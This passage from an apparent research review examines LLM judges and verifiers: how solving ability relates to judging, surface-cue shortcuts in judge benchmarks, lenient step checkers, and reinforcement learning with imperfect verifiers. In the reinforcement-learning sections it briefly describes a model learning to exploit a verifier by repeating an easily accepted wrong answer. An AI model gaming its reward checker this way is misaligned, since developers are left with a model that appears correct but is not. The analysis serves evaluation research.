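### Solving a question and judging an answer to it

Comparing results on individual questions avoids some of these problems. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had three weaker models answer 100 questions from each of 21 tasks, including school mathematics, writing and the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro. Eleven stronger models answered the same questions and, separately, judged whether the weaker models' answers were right, reasoning step by step both times.

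Models that solved more questions in a dataset generally also judged better on that dataset, but the link was much weaker for individual questions. Lin and colleagues measured whether a judge that had solved a question was more likely to give the right verdict on another model's answer to it, using partial correlation to control for whether that answer was right. Of the 33 correlations they report in detail, one for each judge on each of three datasets, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. They conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

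This conclusion is too strong, because a correlation between two yes-or-no variables can be low even when one strongly affects the other. Suppose a judge solves 95% of the questions and gives the right verdict on 70% of the answers. Even if it misjudged every answer to a question it couldn't solve, the correlation would be only 0.35. This limit matters most for school mathematics, where the strongest judges solved almost every question.

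There is better evidence that knowing the answer is not enough to judge reliably. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% when judging wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions that they had answered correctly in separate conversations. Some of these failures may occur because a model that solves a question once may not solve it every time. Others probably occur because models don't readily report errors.

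The researchers then gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. A rise was to be expected, because each judge was now comparing answers with a reference that was sometimes wrong. On MMLU-Pro, having the reference improved the verdicts of judges that answered more than half the questions correctly. A developer can therefore use a model's exam score in a subject as a rough guide to how well it will judge short answers there, provided the model writes its own answer first. How to do this for a legal opinion is much less clear, because an opinion can be sound without resembling the judge's own.

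### Reliability figures that describe the answers

Some researchers compare judges by reliability statistics borrowed from educational testing, because these need no correct labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, warns that such a figure may describe the answers more than the judge. One of the statistics is KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank a set of answers:

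KR-20 = *K*/(*K* − 1) × (1 − Σ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ) / σ²).

*K* is the number of items, *p*ₖ is the share of answers that pass item *k*, and σ² is the variance of the answers' total scores. In an invented example, half the answers pass each of ten items, so the sum of *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ) is 2.5. If the total scores have a variance of 5, KR-20 is 0.56. If the answers are closer in quality and the variance is 3, KR-20 falls to 0.19, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

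Zhu found the same effect with a real judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten claims and got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts. In simulations that kept the judge's error rate fixed, changing how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge could therefore look far more reliable in mathematics than in law only because the mathematics answers in the test varied more. KR-20 can also hide an obvious bias towards accepting claims. This judge accepted 10.4% of the claims missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present.

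A good average score can also hide differences between the parts of a single judging task. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 open models with eight people who had rated 1,600 news summaries. The models' and people's estimates of quality correlated at 0.37. The researchers then predicted each judge's rating from the summary's quality and the judge's strictness, and treated large departures from the prediction as a sign that a case was hard. People and models agreed much less about which cases were hard, with a correlation of 0.145.

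Models had more trouble judging factual consistency (whether the summary matched the article) than coherence. About 75% of consistency ratings counted as hard for the models, compared with 35% of coherence ratings. For people, the figures were 51% and 57%. A reader can assess coherence from the summary alone but has to compare it with the article to assess consistency, so models may judge the two differently. However, the study counted cases as hard when ratings were erratic, which doesn't necessarily mean they were wrong.

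### Insight into one's own accuracy in people

Psychologists have asked a similar question about metacognition, a person's insight into their own accuracy. In a typical experiment, people answer many questions and rate their confidence in each answer. Those with good insight are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Researchers adjust this measure of insight for how well each person does the task, just as a comparison of judges has to allow for solving ability.

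Rouault and colleagues (2018), in *Human Metacognition Across Domains*, combined the results of earlier experiments. People's insight into their own performance was correlated across senses. The researchers found no correlation between insight into perception and insight into memory, but cautioned that the experiments may have been too small to detect one. Brain imaging showed some confidence signals common to different tasks and others specific to one task. Mazancieux and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, tested a larger group on four tasks, including perception and memory, and found that insight was positively correlated across them. They interpret this as evidence for a partly general ability.

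The human evidence therefore fits the graded-mix view best, but it has little direct bearing on language models. These experiments measure how well people judge their own answers, which is closer to a model's self-judgement than to checking someone else's work. They are more useful as a warning about method, because small studies did not settle the question even with a standard measure and adjustments for ability.

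### Changing one thing at a time

Comparing scores can't show what a judge responded to, so Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested judges on pairs of scientific claims that differed in one respect. The judge had to assess whether each claim went further than its evidence. Some edits changed the substance. For example, "The method may improve performance in this basin" might become a claim about all basins, or lose the word "may". Other edits changed only the style, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

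A language model wrote the edits, and three people decided whether each one made the claim go further than the evidence. Human review matters here because another language model might have missed the same changes as the judges. The final test had 246 pairs that differed in substance and 96 that differed in style. Each judge gave a graded score, which the researchers converted to a verdict using a cut-off that kept at least 90% of verdicts the same after changes of style.

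On average, the seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of style edits but changed it after only 31.9% of substantive edits. The table gives the average for each type of edit.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Remove the conditions under which the result held | Yes | 37.9% |
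| Present one observation as a general fact | Yes | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Add a word such as "substantially" | Yes | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Make the wording more formal | No | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | No | 2.9% |

The judges responded more to changes of substance than to changes of style, so their verdicts were not arbitrary. But stability under changes of style is not evidence of skill on its own, because a judge that gave every sentence the same verdict would score 100% for stability. The judges also varied widely in how often they responded to changes of substance. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to 56.1% of them and Llama 4 Scout to 9.3%, although both were stable under changes of style.

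The 94.5% figure is less general than it looks. It doesn't cover added length, one of the best-known influences on judges, because Chen and colleagues dropped edits that padded or elaborated a sentence after the three people could not agree on whether such edits changed its meaning. A judge may also notice that a claim has become stronger and still consider it acceptable, and the test would count this as a failure to respond. The researchers report testing four domains but give no separate results for each, so the study can't show whether the same judges respond to substance in every domain. Their abstract also includes a finding about prompts that ask for accuracy, although they state later in the paper that they did not measure it.

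The method would still suit a test of general checking, because judging one-word edits can require very different abilities. In the six-year version of the limitation argument, moving the lawsuit from 2022 to 2020 makes the argument sound, and a judge can tell this by subtraction. Detecting a change from "six years" to "ten years" requires knowledge of the statute. Suppose a judge responded to the first type of edit in every subject, but to the second only where it knew the facts. It would have a general procedure for checking and knowledge limited to certain subjects, which its average accuracy could not reveal.

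### What a program can score without reading the argument

Chen and colleagues also examined the datasets that developers use to test judges. Each item is a pair of responses, and the judge has to choose the one labeled as better. The researchers trained simple classifiers only on surface features, such as length, punctuation and short sequences of letters. These classifiers reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in four public datasets, where guessing would reproduce 50%.

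The highest figure, 67.4%, was for human votes in MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations. In RewardBench, the better response was the shorter one in 59.7% of pairs. Its designers had tried to stop judges from succeeding by preferring long responses, but a judge could now gain by preferring short ones. RM-Bench, which presents its responses in three styles, was the most resistant, at 54.7%.

A judge that scores 67% on MT-Bench may have learned nothing about the quality of an argument, although the score alone doesn't show that the judge relies on surface features.

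The surface patterns were also mostly specific to each dataset. Only two combinations had labels similar enough for the researchers to train a classifier on one dataset and test it on another. In those tests, the classifier's agreement with the labels was only 0.16 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So a checker that has learned the surface features of one dataset can lose most of its advantage on another, even if both are meant to measure the same thing.

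### Step checkers that accept plausible errors

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness in mathematics checkers. The paper compares how often several step checkers accept correct steps and reject wrong ones in PRMBench, a test of mathematical reasoning. GPT-4o is a general judge, included for comparison. The last column is the average of the other two.

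| Model | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps rejected (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4 | 30.7 | 63.0 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 21.2 | 58.4 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3 | 50.9 | 67.1 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3 | 73.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 58.2 | 70.6 |

Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 69% of the wrong steps. GenPRM-7B had the opposite bias and rejected nearly half of the correct ones, yet their averages are almost the same. The two seem to differ mainly in how often they accept a step, and much less in how well they distinguish right steps from wrong ones.

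Agrawal and colleagues trace the leniency partly to the training labels. In PRM800K, a widely used set of labelled solutions, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. A solution with nine sound steps and one error contributes nine steps labelled correct and one labelled wrong. A checker that can't assess a step does best in training by scoring it near 0.73, which means it accepts the step if the cut-off is 0.5. A checker is most likely to do this with fluent, familiar-looking errors.

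Their training method, PRISM, compares a correct step with a wrong one that follows the same earlier steps. It minimizes

−log σ(*r*_correct − *r*_wrong),

where *r* is the checker's score for a step and σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. The only way to reduce this loss is to score the correct step higher than the wrong one, so general leniency no longer helps. Because both steps continue the same solution, the checker can't succeed by recognizing an easy problem either.

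PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, a clear improvement, but nearly half were still accepted. To get more examples without paying for labels, the researchers created many of the wrong steps by taking a later step from the same solution and presenting it too early. Such a step may be true, and it is wrong only because the solution hasn't reached it yet. The checker may therefore have learned more about the order of a solution than about false statements. The pairs come from mathematics, so the study provides no evidence about transfer to other subjects.

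Accepting wrong answers does particular harm when a developer uses a checker to choose among many attempts. Suppose a solver is right with probability *p*, and the checker accepts every right answer and a share α of the wrong ones. With enough attempts, the chance that an accepted answer is right approaches

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)α).

If *p* is 0.3 and α is 0.5, about 46% of accepted answers are right, and more attempts won't raise that share. A checker that rejected half of the right answers and all of the wrong ones would need more attempts, but every answer it accepted would be right.

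### How a surface cue transfers and then fails

Suppose a checker accepts tidy answers and rejects untidy ones. If a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong answers are tidy, its AUROC is ½(1 + *t* − *f*). The same formula applies to a probe that repeats a model's own verdicts. The table shows this checker's AUROC on four invented sets of answers.

| Answers | Right answers that are tidy | Wrong answers that are tidy | AUROC |
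|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers from one model | 80% | 30% | 0.75 |
| Legal answers from the same model | 75% | 35% | 0.70 |
| Legal answers from a model that nearly always writes tidily | 95% | 95% | 0.50 |
| Legal answers where the wrong ones often follow a template | 60% | 80% | 0.40 |

The checker has learned nothing about mathematics or law, but a researcher who tested it on only the first two sets would find almost perfect transfer from mathematics to law. It succeeds in both subjects because the same model wrote both sets of answers, and that model's wrong answers are untidily written. Studies of transfer often use one model to answer the questions in every subject, which makes this kind of false transfer more likely.

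The checker then fails when a new model writes the legal answers, although neither the subject nor the checker has changed. A lack of knowledge usually causes a more gradual decline, with more errors in obscure areas of law. A surface cue depends on how the answers were written, so it can stop working everywhere at once. The checker's scores may not reveal the failure. In the third set, it accepts nearly every answer as confidently as before.

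A minimal edit can leave the right and wrong versions of an answer equally tidy. In that case *t* equals *f*, and a checker that judges only by tidiness has an AUROC of 0.5 in any subject. A real checker probably combines surface cues with some ability to find errors, so its AUROC on such pairs is a fairer measure of that ability. Some of the trained verifiers' gains in new subjects might shrink on this test.

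### Biases that appear in every subject

Judges can show the same tendency in every subject even when it has nothing to do with whether answers are correct. All eleven judges tested by Lin and colleagues overestimated the number of correct answers in all three datasets reported in detail. The excess was 1 to 7 percentage points in school mathematics, 11 to 22 on MMLU-Pro, and 23 to 36 in writing. This leniency was one of the judges' most general features, and it made them worse at finding errors.

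A shared bias can also make judging look like a single skill when researchers compare accuracy across subjects. The table shows two invented judges that behave the same way in every subject.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy if 80% of answers are right | Accuracy if 50% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 50% | 86% | 72.5% |
| Strict | 75% | 20% | 76% | 77.5% |

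If 80% of the answers are right in mathematics, law and medicine, the lenient judge is more accurate in all three, although the strict judge is slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With many such judges, accuracy would be highly correlated across subjects, which could be mistaken for one general skill. If the tests in some subjects contained more wrong answers, the rankings would reverse there, and the same judges would appear to have separate skills. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by reporting separately how often each judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

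The safety judges had another general trait. Models that adapted more to one policy change also tended to adapt more to the other, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.65 across the three datasets. Alloula and colleagues found no significant relationship between this trait and accuracy, so a researcher who tested only for consistency across tasks might have mistaken it for skill at judging.

The two methods would be more informative together. Researchers could give many judges minimally edited answers in several subjects, measure how much more often each judge accepts the right version than the wrong one, and compare those differences across subjects after controlling for each judge's knowledge of the subject. None of these studies has done this.

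## Reinforcement learning with a checker outside mathematics and code

Researchers can also test a checker by using it to train another model and measuring whether that model improves. In each round of reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the checker scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a model writes four answers to a legal question and the checker scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. In a common version, the update depends on how far each score is from the average, which is 0.5 here. The first two answers become more likely and the other two less likely. If the second answer relies on a repealed statute, the model will rely on that statute more often, and the checker will have to score more such answers in the next round.

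If the checker can tell correct legal answers from incorrect ones, training a model against it should improve the model's legal answers by an independent measure, such as comparison with known answers. The checker's own scores can't show this improvement, because they would rise even if it were rewarding mistakes. Training is a harder test than scoring a fixed set of answers, since the model increasingly produces whatever the checker accepts. But the outcome also depends on the model and the questions, so a gain or loss doesn't measure the checker alone.

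### Conversation rewards more than truth

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, varied the training questions and the reward separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without chat training, on sets of 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web (mostly in science and engineering), or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model. The verifier compared the final answer with a known correct one, while the reward model was trained on human preferences between responses and was never given a correct answer.

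The table shows accuracy on competition mathematics (MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). It also shows win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two conversation tests in which another language model compares responses.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | GPQA | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 43.4 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 43.4 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
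| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 49.0 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 45.5 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 49.0 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training with a verifier greatly improved the model's conversation, but the gains levelled off far below those from the reward model. An earlier model trained with the same web verifier on 46 times as many prompts scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Yin and colleagues conclude that large gains in conversation require a reward model. They could not test a verifier on chat requests, which have no known answers, so the conclusion covers only mathematics and web prompts.

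This plateau doesn't show that verifiers fail to track truth, because people also want a response to be clear, complete and suited to the request. A perfect truth checker would give a curt correct answer the same reward as a helpful one, and a reward model could raise win rates without making answers more accurate. The chat-trained model kept its advantage on Arena-Hard when the researchers adjusted for length and formatting. Under a second judge, its AlpacaEval lead over the model trained on mathematics with a verifier fell from 31.3 points to 13.0.

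GPQA comes closer to measuring truth outside mathematics. The chat-trained model gained 5.6 points there, but versions trained with two smaller reward models scored 41.9 and 42.9, slightly below the untrained model. The test has only 198 questions, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

The mathematics scores show why it is risky to judge how well a checker assesses mathematics by how much a model improves when trained with it. Training on chat with a reward model raised MATH500 accuracy by 7.6 points, almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier, although the reward model was mostly scoring conversation. Just 1,000 chat requests gave 4.8 of the 7.6 points, which suggests that training brought out an ability the trained model already had. The improvement was real, since reasoning errors fell and better formatting explained little of it. A run with random rewards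 would help show how much of the improvement depended on the checker.

### Checkers that have the answer

The web verifier in this experiment came from General-Reasoner, a project that extended reinforcement learning to many subjects, including business, economics and history. The verifier only checks answers against a reference, which takes little knowledge of the subject, so its success across subjects does not show general judgment. If the reference is wrong, it will reward answers that make the same mistake.

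Even matching an answer to a reference can be difficult when the answer is complicated. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) built Principia VerifyBench from cases where the rule-based program math-verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether a mathematical answer matched the reference. They kept the 168 cases on which two human annotators agreed. They then used three checkers to train Qwen3-4B-Base on DeepScaleR, which mostly has short answers, and on the Principia Collection, which has answers such as matrices and equations.

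| Checker | Agreement with people (%) | Average score after DeepScaleR | Average score after Principia |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 5.95 | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| General-Reasoner's verifier | 82.74 | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a general model | 95.24 | 30.45 | 31.80 |

Before training, the model averaged 13.31 on the same mathematics and science tests. The choice of checker hardly mattered for short answers, but on Principia, training with General-Reasoner's verifier left the model worse than before. Math-verify did less harm, even though it agreed with people far less often on the benchmark. The benchmark understates that agreement because it contains only cases where math-verify disagreed with o3, and o3 was usually right.

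Aggarwal and colleagues infer that even a slightly imperfect verifier can badly damage training. The kind of error probably matters as well as the number of errors. If a verifier accepts one type of wrong answer that is easy to write, the model can learn to give it to every question, even if such answers were rare in the benchmark. In another experiment in the same paper, which used a different model and different problems, General-Reasoner's verifier improved results in mathematics. A verifier's record on one set of questions therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be useful on another, even when it has the correct answers.

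### Training a judge without references

Aggarwal and colleagues also tested judges without reference answers. They trained Qwen3-32B to assess the answers of a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, to mathematics and physics problems. The judge then supplied the reward while the smaller model trained on 3,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the smaller model's average accuracy in five mathematics contests.

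| Source of the reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.20 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained as a judge | 41.88 |
| Trained judge without references | 43.41 |
| Trained judge with references | 43.24 |
| Judge trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B | 41.08 |
| Judge trained on answers from Qwen3-8B | 40.41 |

This is good evidence that a model without references can judge mathematics well enough to teach a weaker model. But the result is a poor measure of how good the judge is, because references made the trained judge about 10 points more accurate on a separate test without improving the model it taught.

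The last two rows show a failure of transfer within mathematics. These judges became more accurate on answers from the models they had learned from, but no more useful than the untrained judge for teaching Qwen3-1.7B. The contests are short, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance. Still, a checker's usefulness may depend on which model wrote the answers as well as on the answers' subject.

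The smaller model also improved on physics problems, from 15.57% to 18.75%. The judge scored only mathematics answers during that training, so the gain shows that solving ability transferred but does not show whether the judge could assess physics. For open-ended requests, the researchers used Qwen3-1.7B itself as the judge, without training it for the task. Their method worked in both settings, but they did not test whether a judge trained on mathematics would work for conversation.

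### A verifier that helped on one test and hurt on another

*When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026) used the same type of verifier on two sets of questions about images. A model wrote four answers to each question, and one of two Gemini models scored them without seeing the correct answer. Direct preference optimization then trained the answering model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one. This method used a fixed set of answers instead of repeated rounds, but it depends on the checker in much the same way.

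On MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, one model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 65.0% to 73.0%. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions from many subjects, six combinations of model and verifier gained an average of 3.52 points on the questions used for training but lost 1.42 points on held-out ones. The combination that had succeeded on MathVista lost 0.8 points. A developer who looked only at the training questions would have missed the held-out losses, which Lin calls "silent negative transfer".

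The verifiers' mistakes explain only part of the poor result. When Lin used the known answers to order each pair correctly, the average held-out gain on MMMU was still only 0.80 points. Even a perfect checker would therefore have improved these models little with these data. The verifiers' mistakes lowered the average by about 2.2 points. The size of the loss is uncertain because there were only 200 held-out questions and the six results ranged from −4.9 to +0.7.

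Lin separates the two problems by comparing three directions in which training could change the model's weights. One follows the verifier's preferences, another follows correct preferences on the training questions, and the last follows correct preferences on the held-out questions. Let *F* be the cosine of the angle between the first two and *T* the cosine of the angle between the last two. If

arccos *F* + arccos *T* < 90°,

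then a small update in the verifier's direction must also help on the held-out questions, at least by the measure that training optimizes. On MathVista, *F* was 0.76 and *T* was 0.78, giving angles of about 41° and 39°, so the condition held. For one combination on MMMU, *F* was 0.38 and *T* was 0.31, and the angles added up to about 140°. That guarantees nothing either way, but the measured cosine between the verifier's direction and the held-out one was −0.13, so the verifier was pushing the model slightly the wrong way.

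Keeping only pairs in which the verifier was very confident in the preferred answer turned the average loss of 1.42 points into a gain of 0.98 and helped in all six combinations. So the verifiers' scores on MMMU contained useful information, but training on some of their preferences did harm. For the combination with the negative cosine, filtering raised the cosine to 0.22, yet the model still finished 2.3 points below its starting accuracy. The direction of the first small update evidently doesn't reliably predict the final result.

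The study shows that a verifier's usefulness for training can fail to carry over to new questions. It doesn't test whether a verifier trained to check mathematics would work in other domains, because the verifiers were general-purpose models with no special training in checking mathematics.

### Judging an answer and judging the reasoning

A model can also become a better or worse checker as a side effect of learning to solve problems. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist in each of five domains: mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and software tool use. It also trained one model on all five domains together and combined the specialists in two ways. All nine models judged their own answers in every domain except tool use, once from the final answer alone and once from the full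 reasoning.

Models that solved more problems were better at judging final answers (a correlation of 0.63) but worse at judging full reasoning (−0.53). This suggests that recognizing a right answer and following an argument are separate abilities, but the evidence is weak. Neither correlation would be statistically significant even if the nine models were independent, and they all had the same origin. The negative correlation also weakens to about −0.35 when recalculated from the published scores without the model trained on all five domains.

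The positive correlation may not reflect better judgment. The paper seems to score judges by plain accuracy in judging their own answers, so a lenient judge scores higher when more of the answers are right, even if its judgment hasn't changed.

Scores for individual models are more informative. The table shows how well four of them judged full reasoning.

| Training after the worked examples | Mathematics | Instruction following | Code | Science |
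|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 | 72.3 | 95.7 | 73.4 |
| Mathematics | 93.8 | 64.2 | 93.7 | 56.2 |
| Tool use | 95.3 | 88.5 | 99.4 | 81.1 |
| All five domains | 86.2 | 27.5 | 76.1 | 42.6 |

Training the model to solve mathematics problems slightly improved its judgment of mathematical reasoning but worsened its judgment in the other three domains. Training it in tool use improved its judgment in all four domains, although it got only a little better at solving most of the problems. *To Mix or To Merge* attributes this to practice at checking the result of each tool call before taking the next step. This is some evidence that a checking habit learned in one domain can help in others, but it comes from a single training run, and the model judged only its own answers.

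The score of 27.5 probably reflects excessive strictness. The paper suggests that judges of instruction following accept wrong answers when the reasoning states an intention that the answer doesn't carry out. But this model followed about 94% of the instructions correctly, so accepting wrong answers could lower its accuracy as a judge by only about 6 points. If the score is plain accuracy, the model must have rejected most of its own right answers.

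### Reports of a universal verifier at OpenAI

In 2025, press reports described a "universal verifier" at OpenAI, in which one language model researches another's answers in various sources and then grades them. The reports left the technical details unclear. If they are accurate, this research could give a checker knowledge it lacks. For example, a checker that looked up the statute could reject the ten-year version of the limitation argument. It would still need to find the right source and apply it correctly.

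Commentators linked the verifier to OpenAI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* doesn't mention such a verifier. According to the article, OpenAI said it had optimized the model "very little" for the competition and attributed the result to more general advances in reinforcement learning and computing. OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek also said the model would fix only some of the limitations of current language models.

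A general training method doesn't guarantee a general checker, because developers could use the same method to train a separate checker for each subject. Success in a mathematics competition is consistent with either a general checker or separate ones. Neither the press descriptions nor The Decoder gives the verifier's training subjects, its error rates in subjects left out of training, or independent measurements of models trained against it in those left-out subjects.
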